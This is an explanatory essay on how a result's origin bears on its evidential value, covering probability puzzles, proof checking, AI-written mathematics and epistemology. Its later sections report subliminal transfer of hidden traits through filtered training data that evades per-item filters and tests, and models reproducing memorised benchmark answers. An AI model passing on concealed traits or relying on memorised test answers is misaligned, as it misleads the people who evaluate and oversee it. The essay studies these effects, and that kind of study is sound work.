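Even a small habit of the host can change what we should believe. Rosenthal describes a tired host who always reveals a goat but, given a choice, opens the door with the lower number. If a contestant picks door 1 and this host opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2, because otherwise the host would have opened door 2. Switching therefore always wins. If the host opens door 2, switching to door 3 wins only half the time.

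A real contestant might not know the host's habits. Fallis and Lewis mention a possible host who offers a switch only when the contestant has already picked the car, so switching always loses. Suppose the contestant thinks the host is either this kind or the standard kind. Switching is then the better choice only if the contestant thought, before any door opened, that the standard host was more likely.

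### Does the experimenter's plan matter?

People disagree much more about a case from statistics. An experimenter who wants to know whether a coin is biased towards heads tosses it 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with the third tail on the last toss. The experimenter might have planned to toss it 12 times, or to keep going until the third tail. Either plan could have produced this sequence of tosses.

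A common way to answer is with a *p-value*, the probability that a fair coin would give a result that points to bias at least as strongly as the actual one. Under the first plan, such a result is 9 or more heads in 12 tosses. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 299 qualify, so the one-sided p-value is 0.073. Under the second plan, it is 9 or more heads before the third tail, which means at most 2 tails in the first 11 tosses. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 tosses, 67 qualify, so the p-value is 0.033. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is statistically significant under the second plan but not under the first.

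Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion about the coin under either plan. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The coefficients differ because the first plan allows three tails to fall anywhere among 12 tosses, which can happen in 220 ways, while under the second plan the last toss must be a tail and the other two tails can fall among the first 11 tosses in 55 ways. The result is four times as probable under the first plan whatever θ is, so this factor cancels out of any likelihood ratio. Under both plans, a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time makes the result 4.8 times as probable as a fair coin does.

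According to the *likelihood principle*, all the evidence a result gives about θ lies in how its probability varies with θ. Two results whose probabilities are proportional, like these, therefore give the same evidence. Supporters find it odd that a private intention should matter. Suppose two people watch the same 12 tosses, one planning to stop after 12 and the other at the third tail, which comes on the last toss. Both stop at the same moment but report different p-values.

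*Frequentist* statisticians judge a method by how often it would lead to mistakes if people used it repeatedly. The plan matters to them because it determines what else could have happened. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin, calculates the p-value after every toss as if that number of tosses had been planned, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. The experimenter will get a "significant" result within 20 tosses about 10 percent of the time, and is certain to get one eventually if there is no limit on the number of tosses. Readers who knew about this policy would be right not to take the reported p-value at face value.

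A supporter of the likelihood principle can reply that the trouble comes from using p-values. If someone keeps tossing a fair coin until the likelihood ratio in favour of the 75 percent coin reaches 20, the chance of ever succeeding is at most 1 in 20. But this limit holds only if the experimenter names the rival hypothesis in advance. If the experimenter can choose whichever bias best fits the tosses, the ratio will eventually reach 20 even with a fair coin. A Bayesian avoids this by spreading probability over the possible biases before the first toss. Many frequentists object because people who start with different probabilities can draw different conclusions from the same data.

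The two sides are partly answering different questions. A drug regulator who wants to limit how often useless drugs win approval has good reason to ask about a trial's stopping plan. Someone who already has probabilities for the coin's possible biases, and wants to update them on these 12 tosses, has good reason to ignore when the tossing was meant to stop. The two sides disagree about which question an account of evidence should answer, and the arithmetic doesn't settle that.

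However, both sides would want to know if the experimenter had run ten sets of 12 tosses and reported only the set with the most heads. With a fair coin, there is about a 53 percent chance that at least one of the ten sets has 9 or more heads. Unlike deciding when to stop, reporting only the best set hides some of the tosses from the reader.

### Reports that leave something out

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky works through a small example of selective reporting. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2/3 of the time or one that lands heads 1/3 of the time. Each head therefore doubles the odds on the first kind, and each tail halves them. Somebody tosses the coin ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. What this tells a listener depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention:

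- If the speaker had decided to report those three tosses whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads.
- If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.
- If the speaker would have reported those tosses only after becoming more than 98 percent sure that the coin favours heads, there must have been at least eight heads, and the odds are at least 64 to 1 in favour of heads.

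The listener should therefore compare how likely a speaker with this policy would be to say these words if the coin favoured heads and if it didn't. Considering only how likely three heads are ignores the speaker's choice of what to say, which is the same mistake as ignoring the host's habits.

*The Bottom Line* (2007), another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes someone who selects evidence to fit a conclusion. Two sealed boxes are for sale at an auction, and one of them contains a diamond. There are signs of which box it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, but none is conclusive. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and box B's owner outbids box A's. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with true statements that favour B, leaving out everything that favours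 A. A second person, who is simply curious, lists all the signs, weighs them, and then writes that B has an 85 percent chance of containing the diamond.

The curious person's last line depends on the signs, while the arguer's depends only on who paid more, so Yudkowsky says the arguer's line is evidence of nothing else. He intends this mainly as advice about one's own thinking. If a driver decides not to pay for new brakes and then looks for reasons why the car is fine, those reasons don't make the car any safer.

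dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that it is usually harder to argue convincingly for something false. This seems right about the argument as a whole, even if the last line by itself tells us nothing. Suppose a hired arguer can find five good signs for 90 percent of boxes that contain diamonds and for 60 percent of those that don't. Hearing five good signs should then raise a listener's probability that the diamond is in box B from 50 to 60 percent. If the arguer can't manage five, the probability should fall to 20 percent, although every sign the arguer mentioned was true and favoured B. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* gets a similar result from a statistical model in which each argument is a data point and the listener allows for the missing ones.

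In a discussion below his essay on filtered evidence, Yudkowsky describes how this would feel to a listener. The listener's probability for B starts at 50 percent and rises with each point in B's favour, then drops sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the listener now knows that no more points are coming. Another participant adds that the probability can fall sooner if the arguer opens with poor arguments, since people usually put their better ones first, and Yudkowsky agrees.

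Asking people to reach their conclusions last may seem unrealistic. *Against the Bottom Line* objects that people generally reach a conclusion by intuition, then look for an argument and check whether it holds up. One reply is that people may start from a conclusion, but should ask how good the process that produced it was. This keeps what is useful in Yudkowsky's essay. An experienced mechanic's hunch about a noise in the brakes comes before any argument, but it depends on the noise. The mechanic would also drop the hunch if an inspection went against it, which the hired arguer would never do.

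Suspicion of selected evidence is easy to abuse, since people can use it to dismiss anything they don't want to hear. Yudkowsky warns against this in both essays. Someone who already knows the best arguments on each side has little reason to suspect an opponent of hiding important facts. The blue stamp is also still evidence, no matter who points it out. The suspicion is most useful to someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side.

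### Argument and authority

Who makes an argument matters much less once the listener can hear all of it and check it. *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of Arthur, who hears two surprising claims about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Arthur gives Barry's claim a probability of 90 percent and Charles's 10 percent, which is reasonable if he has only their word. Barry's advantage nearly disappears once both present full technical cases that are equally good and Arthur checks the references.

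It doesn't work the other way round. When David gives a good argument for a claim about physics and Ernie gives a bad one for another, learning that they have the same credentials does little to close the gap between them. Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal chain. A claim's being true tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's opinion is thus a sign that good arguments exist, and someone who has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

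P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The equation holds only if the reader can assess the argument fully. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says technical arguments are just impressive noises to a reader who can't follow them. He adds that experts are more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and that it can take decades of experience to judge whether a step in an argument is sound. He would therefore trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself on the same point about probability. Even so, when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he could settle the matter with algebra.

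These exceptions are large for most readers of technical work. Suppose a lay reader finds 90 percent of sound arguments in some field convincing, but also 60 percent of flawed ones. If half of all arguments are sound, an argument the reader finds convincing has only a 60 percent chance of being sound. A specialist accepts 95 percent of sound arguments and 5 percent of flawed ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, learning that the specialist accepts the argument should raise the reader's probability from 60 to 97 percent. The specialist's opinion matters this much because the reader has only an unreliable impression of the argument's quality, which doesn't screen off authority as the argument itself would.

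### The genetic fallacy

The *genetic fallacy* is treating a claim's origin as settling whether the claim is true when it does not. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. Anyone who rejected the structure for that reason would be ignoring the experiments that support it. Given those experimental results, the dream makes no difference to the probability that benzene has a ring.

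Appealing to a claim's origin is not a fallacy when the origin was the only reason to believe the claim. Someone who believes it is three o'clock only because the hall clock shows three should stop relying on the clock after learning that it stopped yesterday, but should not conclude that it isn't three o'clock. The stopped clock would show three whatever the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the person should return to the probability that the other evidence supports. An origin counts against a claim only if the result was more likely to appear when the claim is false. For instance, if the owner of an empty box is more willing to pay someone to argue that it contains a diamond, then learning that an owner has hired an arguer is evidence that the box is empty.

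### You just believe that because

*Debunking arguments* try to undermine a belief by explaining how the person came to hold it. Naming a cause isn't enough, since every belief has causes. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with the belief that Tom has a baby boy. White remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. This memory partly causes the belief, but it is also a good reason for it, so explaining the belief this way doesn't undermine it.

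It is more troubling to learn that a belief was caused by something that gives no reason to hold it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied philosophy at Oxford in his day mostly accepted a distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and truths that depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen had studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction, but he thought he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

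If Oxford would have led Cohen to accept the distinction whether or not it was sound, his accepting it is no better as evidence than the copied stock sheet. But Cohen also had arguments for the distinction, and one might expect them to make it irrelevant where he learned them. White doubts that learning about such causes is enough by itself to undermine a belief.

But Cohen had to judge those arguments with a mind that Oxford had trained, and equally able people at Harvard considered much the same arguments and were not convinced. His sense that the arguments are good may therefore also come from his Oxford training, which puts him in something like the position of the lay reader with an unreliable impression. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), the philosopher Katia Vavova defends a middle position, that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good reason to think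 they are mistaken, provided that the reason doesn't rely on the belief in question. Cohen has some reason of this kind, because able colleagues disagree with him. Somebody who believes in the periodic table because their parents were chemists has none, since chemists would have taught their children something else if the experiments had come out differently.

Debunking arguments about morality are harder to assess. One holds that the belief that parents ought to care for their children would have spread because it kept children alive, whether or not it is true. If so, the fact that nearly everyone finds it obvious is no evidence for it. Evolution also explains why people trust their eyes, but that explanation supports the trust, because people who saw cliffs accurately were more likely to survive. Defenders of moral beliefs reply that nobody can tell whether evolution led people towards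 the moral truth or away from it without assuming something about what that truth is. If children's welfare matters, evolution led people in the right direction. Debunkers can object that this reply uses a moral belief to support moral beliefs. Defenders can answer that eyesight has the same problem, since any evidence that cliffs are real also came through the senses.

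## When can a check on the result replace knowledge of its origin?

Once someone has carefully counted the bottles, the origin of the stock sheet gives no further evidence about whether the sheet is accurate. Most checks are less thorough. How well they can replace knowledge of a result's origin depends largely on their *false-pass rate*, the share of wrong results they accept.

Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true before a source asserts it. The source might be one that is right 99 percent of the time or one that is right only 60 percent of the time. The claim is then put through a check that passes every true claim and one in 1,000 false claims. If it passes, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 1,000, whichever source it came from.

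| | Better source | Worse source |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the check | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Odds before the check | 99 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Odds after a pass | 99,000 to 1 | 1,500 to 1 |
| Probability after a pass | 0.99999 | 0.9993 |

The check reduces the gap between the sources from 39 percentage points to less than a tenth of a point. The origin still makes some difference, since the odds that a claim is true remain 66 times as high with the better source. Among 100,000 checked claims from each source, about one from the better source and 67 from the worse one would be false. But for a single decision of ordinary importance, few people would go to much trouble to find out which source they had.

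### How wrong results get past a check

This calculation no longer holds if the source can keep trying. Suppose another source submits 10,000 wrong candidates and one right one to the same check. About ten of the wrong ones will pass along with the right one, so a result that passes has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. In general, if a source submits *R* right candidates and *W* wrong ones, and the check's false-pass rate is *f*, the odds that a passing result is right are *R* to *fW*. The reader therefore needs to know roughly how many candidates failed, which can't be learned from the passing results alone.

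The calculation also assumes that the check catches every source's mistakes equally well. An old check on multiplication, called casting out nines, adds up the digits of each number repeatedly, until one digit is left. For 23 × 17, the 23 becomes 5 and the 17 becomes 8. Their product is 40, which becomes 4, so an answer passes if it also becomes 4, as the right answer, 391, does. The clerk who forgets a carry writes 371, which becomes 2 and fails. The clerk who loses count writes 368 or 414, which become 8 and 9 and also fail. But the misprint in the table, 319, has the same digits as 391, so it passes.

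Casting out nines lets through about one in nine wrong numbers picked at random, but it lets through every answer whose only error is the order of its digits. To judge how much to trust a pass, the manager needs to know what kinds of mistakes the source tends to make. A dishonest source that knew about the check could make only mistakes that pass it.

Finally, the check must test the property that matters. Dividing 391 by 17 would show any mistake in the multiplication, but it wouldn't show that there were really 24 crates. Mathematics comes closer than most fields to meeting all these conditions, whereas a court often has no independent check on an expert's conclusion.

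### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, using a computer. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand small arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer showed that the map couldn't contain it, because one could shrink the map at that point, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend the colouring to the original. So no map needs a fifth colour. The calculations took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could check all of them by hand.

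The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), he argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. People who accepted Appel and Haken's proof had to trust a computer, on empirical grounds. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians whose greatest genius, Simon, stops writing out his proofs, and who come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. He didn't doubt the theorem, and he accepted that there was better evidence for the reliability of computers than for Simon's, but he argued that both justifications are appeals to a reliable source.

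That is a fair description of the 1976 proof, but surveying a proof is also fallible, as Kempe's readers discovered. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formal proof that he had begun with Benjamin Werner. It covered both the human reasoning and the computer calculations, in a language that the program Coq could check step by step. Readers no longer had to trust a program written for this one problem, but they still had to trust Coq's small core, which also checks many other proofs, and to agree that the formal statement expressed the four-colour theorem.

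Nobody can survey every step of Gonthier's proof either, so Tymoczko's observation still applies. But the comparison with Simon is weaker, because a proof checker applies the same rules to everyone's proofs. If Simon wrote his proofs in Coq, the Martians could accept them without relying on his reputation.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of these 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent came with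 complete proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts. The later article still reports that about 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

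For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, the number of problems the model attempted matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes a proof for each of 4,000 problems, and 300 of the proofs are right. Reviewers who accept every right proof and 2 percent of the wrong ones would accept 374 proofs, of which 74, or about 20 percent, would be wrong. If the model had attempted 400 problems and still got 300 right, the same reviewers would accept only two wrong proofs. This difference shows why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Simon Willison (2026) raised a similar issue about an earlier release of ten proofs, noting that OpenAI gave the cost of each solution but not the number of problems on which it had spent that much without success.

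A correct proof may also be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker such as Lean verifies that a formal statement follows from its definitions and the accepted axioms. It doesn't check whether the statement expresses what its author meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the formal statement would be easy to prove, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and the file might still be named after Goldbach's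 conjecture even though it proves a different statement.

A system that searches for provable statements is especially likely to benefit from mistakes like this. If 40 of 4,000 formal statements are accidentally easy, and the system proves those 40 and 160 others, a fifth of its successes would prove the wrong statement, although only 1 percent of the statements contained a mistake. Each of those proofs would still be valid, so somebody who understands the problem has to read the definitions and the statement. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

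In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. If he is right, the Lean proof supports the theorem but doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is sound.

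The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The official problem has two parts, and OpenAI claimed only the first, that the theory is mathematically consistent. The ordinary-language proof is 1,147 pages long. On 10 November, a committee of five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied, though they wrote that they did "not claim to fully understand" it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had instead checked that the Lean version, which is about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. This was a sensible way to divide the work, with the physicists judging whether the problem was the right one and the computer checking the steps.

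Lean proofs also contain no evidence of who or what wrote them. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper in the October release came from one prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model to replicate the results. People can use a theorem without knowing how its proof was produced, but they need to know this to judge what the model can do by itself.

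### Numbers that pass on a preference

A check can also pass every item in a dataset and miss something about the dataset as a whole. This happens in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. An experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then asks it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything other than numbers, and the experimenter trains a "student" on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and is never given the instruction about owls, but after training it often names owls as its favourite animal.

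The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter trains the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training could change all of a student's parameters freely, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time. When they trained only the smallest kind of *low-rank adapter*, an add-on that restricts how each part of the network can change, the rate rose to 87 percent.

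*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) now seems to have gone too far in arguing that the effect was a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train models with fewer resources. Feng and colleagues found that unrestricted training can also pass on the preference if there is far more data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) produced it in a small model without an adapter.

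Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model. Later evidence is mixed, but a shared base clearly helps. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two different models, OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between different models by comparing each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the typical rise in probability among those students.

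| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows compare small Pythia models of the same design. Even between these models, most of the effect disappears when the teacher and student start from different weights and are trained on their data in a different order. So a developer has good reason to ask which model wrote the training data, particularly if that model may be closely related to the student.

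Skills, as well as preferences, can pass to a student in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher with 97.6 percent accuracy at counting letters wrote answers to thousands of unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on these answers, though it stayed far below the teacher. A control student trained on ordinary answers stayed at 26.6 percent. A student from a different base model did not improve.

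The data can still differ from a neutral teacher's data. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number appeared. The random numbers still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. In those cases the trace was at least partly in the frequencies, which a filter that checks one reply at a time can't detect. A better check might detect the trace, but only if someone knew what to look for.

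Testing the finished student can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues trained one student under an opening instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 97.9 percent of its answers under that instruction, but in only 0.9 percent when the instruction identified it as Qwen. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when answering everyday questions. A tester who knew that the data came from a teacher that loved wolves would know what to look for and where.

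### Answers a model has already seen

A correct answer in a test of ability is normally evidence that the person or system could also solve similar problems. But a pupil who saw the answers to a multiplication test beforehand would get them right whether or not they could multiply, so their correct answers are almost no evidence that they can. AI researchers call it *contamination* when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data.

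SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of programming ability after OpenAI published it in August 2024, was especially exposed to contamination. Its 500 problems are real bugs in public software projects, and their fixes are public too. A model is given a description of the bug and the code before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one of its models questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when the prompt contained only the problem's identification number.

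OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected fixes that worked. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests required features that were missing from the description, and 5.1 percent had other flaws.

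These flawed tests helped detect contamination. A good programmer might fix the fault and still fail, because nothing in the description suggests the required name. A model that uses the right name has probably seen it before. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required.

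OpenAI's evidence shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, including all 30 whose answers it had already seen. It then solved 50 of the 70 new problems, or about 71 percent. A programmer who only wants the original fault repaired doesn't need to know whether the model had seen the answer, provided that the tests cover what the programmer needs. The tests check whether the code works, but they don't show whether the model could have worked out the fix itself.

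OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Scores on its public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark as well. Using private, newly written problems avoids much of the difficulty, because the tester knows more about where the answers could have come from.

### Who found the enzyme system?

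In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

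Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

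The disagreement was about who had made the finding first and whether Claude had made it unaided. Another laboratory could confirm that the DNA pattern exists without settling either question. Mestre was not disputing the finding itself, since he described his own as "essentially the same". Outside scientists cautioned that nobody had yet established what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

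The similarity between the two findings is only weak evidence that one came from the other. Two groups that search the same kind of genetic data may well notice the same pattern, just as two clerks who do the same multiplication correctly will get the same answer. Their agreement makes the finding more credible if they worked independently, but adds little if Claude learned of the pattern from Mestre's files, because both reports would then go back to the same observation. To find out which happened, an investigator would need records of Claude's training data, the exact prompts Anthropic's scientists used, and a log of what each agent did.

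## Is a right answer worth less for being reached by a bad method?

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. Yet most people think knowledge is better than true opinion. The *Meno problem* is to explain why. When nobody is sure whether an answer is right, the way it was reached matters as evidence. In the Meno problem we already know the answer is right, so the way it was reached must matter for some other reason, if it matters at all.

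The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes Plato's own solution. He compared true opinions to the mythical statues of Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. A traveller who only guessed the way to Larissa may turn back if the road seems at first to go in the wrong direction, while one who knows the way will keep going. This is a real advantage of knowledge, but a stubborn guesser would also keep going.

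The same problem arises if a visitor happens to look at the hall clock at three in the afternoon, not knowing that it stopped at three yesterday. The visitor's belief about the time is true, and someone relying on it would be as punctual for a 3:15 meeting as if the clock were working. Most people would still say the visitor didn't know the time.

### Process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, meaning one that mostly yields true beliefs. This theory, *process reliabilism*, is attractive because people don't need to understand a process to benefit from it. A child can know there is a dog in the room by seeing it, without any idea how eyes work.

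Goldman and Olsson (2009) state the reliabilist theory of knowledge in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*. On this theory, a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, a reliable process produced the belief, and the belief meets a further condition that rules out certain kinds of luck. Reliabilists add the last condition because Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can be true only by accident. The hall clock may be such a case. If it had kept good time for years, it was reasonable to trust it, but the belief was true only because of when the person happened to look.

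But we can't call a process reliable until we have said what the process was, and the glance at the hall clock can be described in several ways. The first figure below is invented, and in the second, a clock counts as right if it is within five minutes of the correct time.

| Description of the process | Share of beliefs that are right |
|---|---|
| Reading a clock | 99% |
| Reading a clock that has stopped | 1.4% |
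| Reading, at three o'clock, a clock that stopped at three | 100% |

All three descriptions are accurate, so we can't use the theory to tell whether the belief was justified until we decide which one counts. This is the *generality problem*, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in a 1998 paper. A very broad type, such as "seeing", groups recognizing a friend across a table with identifying a bird at dusk. A very narrow type may cover only one event, in which case its reliability is either perfect or zero.

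In 2004 James Beebe proposed a solution based on Marr's levels of description. On his view, two beliefs come from the same type of process only if the processes solve the same problem with the same algorithm on the same architecture, a condition close to Pylyshyn's strong equivalence. Beebe then narrows the type by adding any feature that changes the share of true beliefs, until no further feature does. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that this narrowing either gives no definite answer or continues until every type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. In the table, adding "at three o'clock" raised the share from 1.4 to 100 percent. If reliabilists allowed that step, a lucky belief would be as justified as any other.

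In everyday life, people describe a method in whatever way suits their purpose. Someone judging whether the visitor was careless would ask how reliable clocks are in general, while someone deciding whether to trust the hall clock tomorrow would ask how reliable that clock is. This is sensible, but it means a belief's justification depends partly on who is asking.

### Two cups of espresso

Even if reliabilists could agree on the right description, they would still have to explain why a reliable origin makes a true belief better. Zagzebski (2003), in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, compares beliefs with coffee. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, but a tap that reliably drips is not, because nobody wants dripping water. Reliability therefore gets its value from the product. A cup of espresso from a reliable machine is no better than an equally tasty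 cup from an unreliable one. Zagzebski argues that a reliable source likewise adds no value to a true belief.

Goldman and Olsson set out the argument like this:

1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
2. If a belief is true, a reliable origin does not make it more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief from an unreliable process.

Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Step 2 depends on *veritism*, the view that all that matters in inquiry is getting true beliefs. Pritchard, in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, considers the problem for Goldman's reliabilism. Zagzebski points out that it also affects theories that require people to have good reasons for their beliefs, if those reasons are valuable only because they lead to truth.

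J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis object that the argument would make good grounds worthless for every belief. If a reliable origin adds nothing to a true belief, it should also add nothing to a false one, and every belief is one or the other. The best answer is probably that good grounds are worth having before anyone knows whether the belief is true. A buyer who can't taste the espresso first has reason to pay more for a cup from the reliable machine, though this doesn't make the coffee any better.

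### The next fork in the road

Goldman and Olsson use two examples to show when a second good adds value to the first. A bank customer who keeps gold in a safe-deposit box and has a certificate for it does not own twice as much gold. But someone with $1,000 is better off with a lottery ticket that has a 10 percent chance of winning another $1,000, because the prize would be additional money. Similarly, a reliable method adds no value to a right answer it has already given, but it is valuable for the chance of further right answers.

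Suppose there are three forks on the way to Larissa. One driver has a navigation device that is right at 95 percent of forks. Another has a device that picks a direction at random, so it is right half the time. Both devices are right at the first fork. The first driver has about a 90 percent chance (0.95 × 0.95) of taking the right road at both remaining forks, while the second has a 25 percent chance. Both drivers have a true belief about the first fork, but only the first is likely to keep forming true beliefs at the others.

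This advantage depends on four conditions that Goldman and Olsson say normally hold. The same kind of problem must come up again, the method must still be available, the person must use it again, and it must still be reliable. If Larissa were just past the first fork, a reliable device would be no better than a lucky one. Some philosophers want to know why knowledge is always better than true belief, which this account doesn't explain. Goldman and Olsson reply that most everyday generalizations allow exceptions, as "birds fly" does.

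*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson, 2009) answers an objection from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who doubted that anybody ever has to choose between knowledge and a true belief. Olsson grants that people can't easily see the difference in their own case, but says others can. For example, a friend might warn a traveller that a local guide's advice about the first fork is right only by luck. The traveller would surely want to know this before hiring the guide for the rest of the journey.

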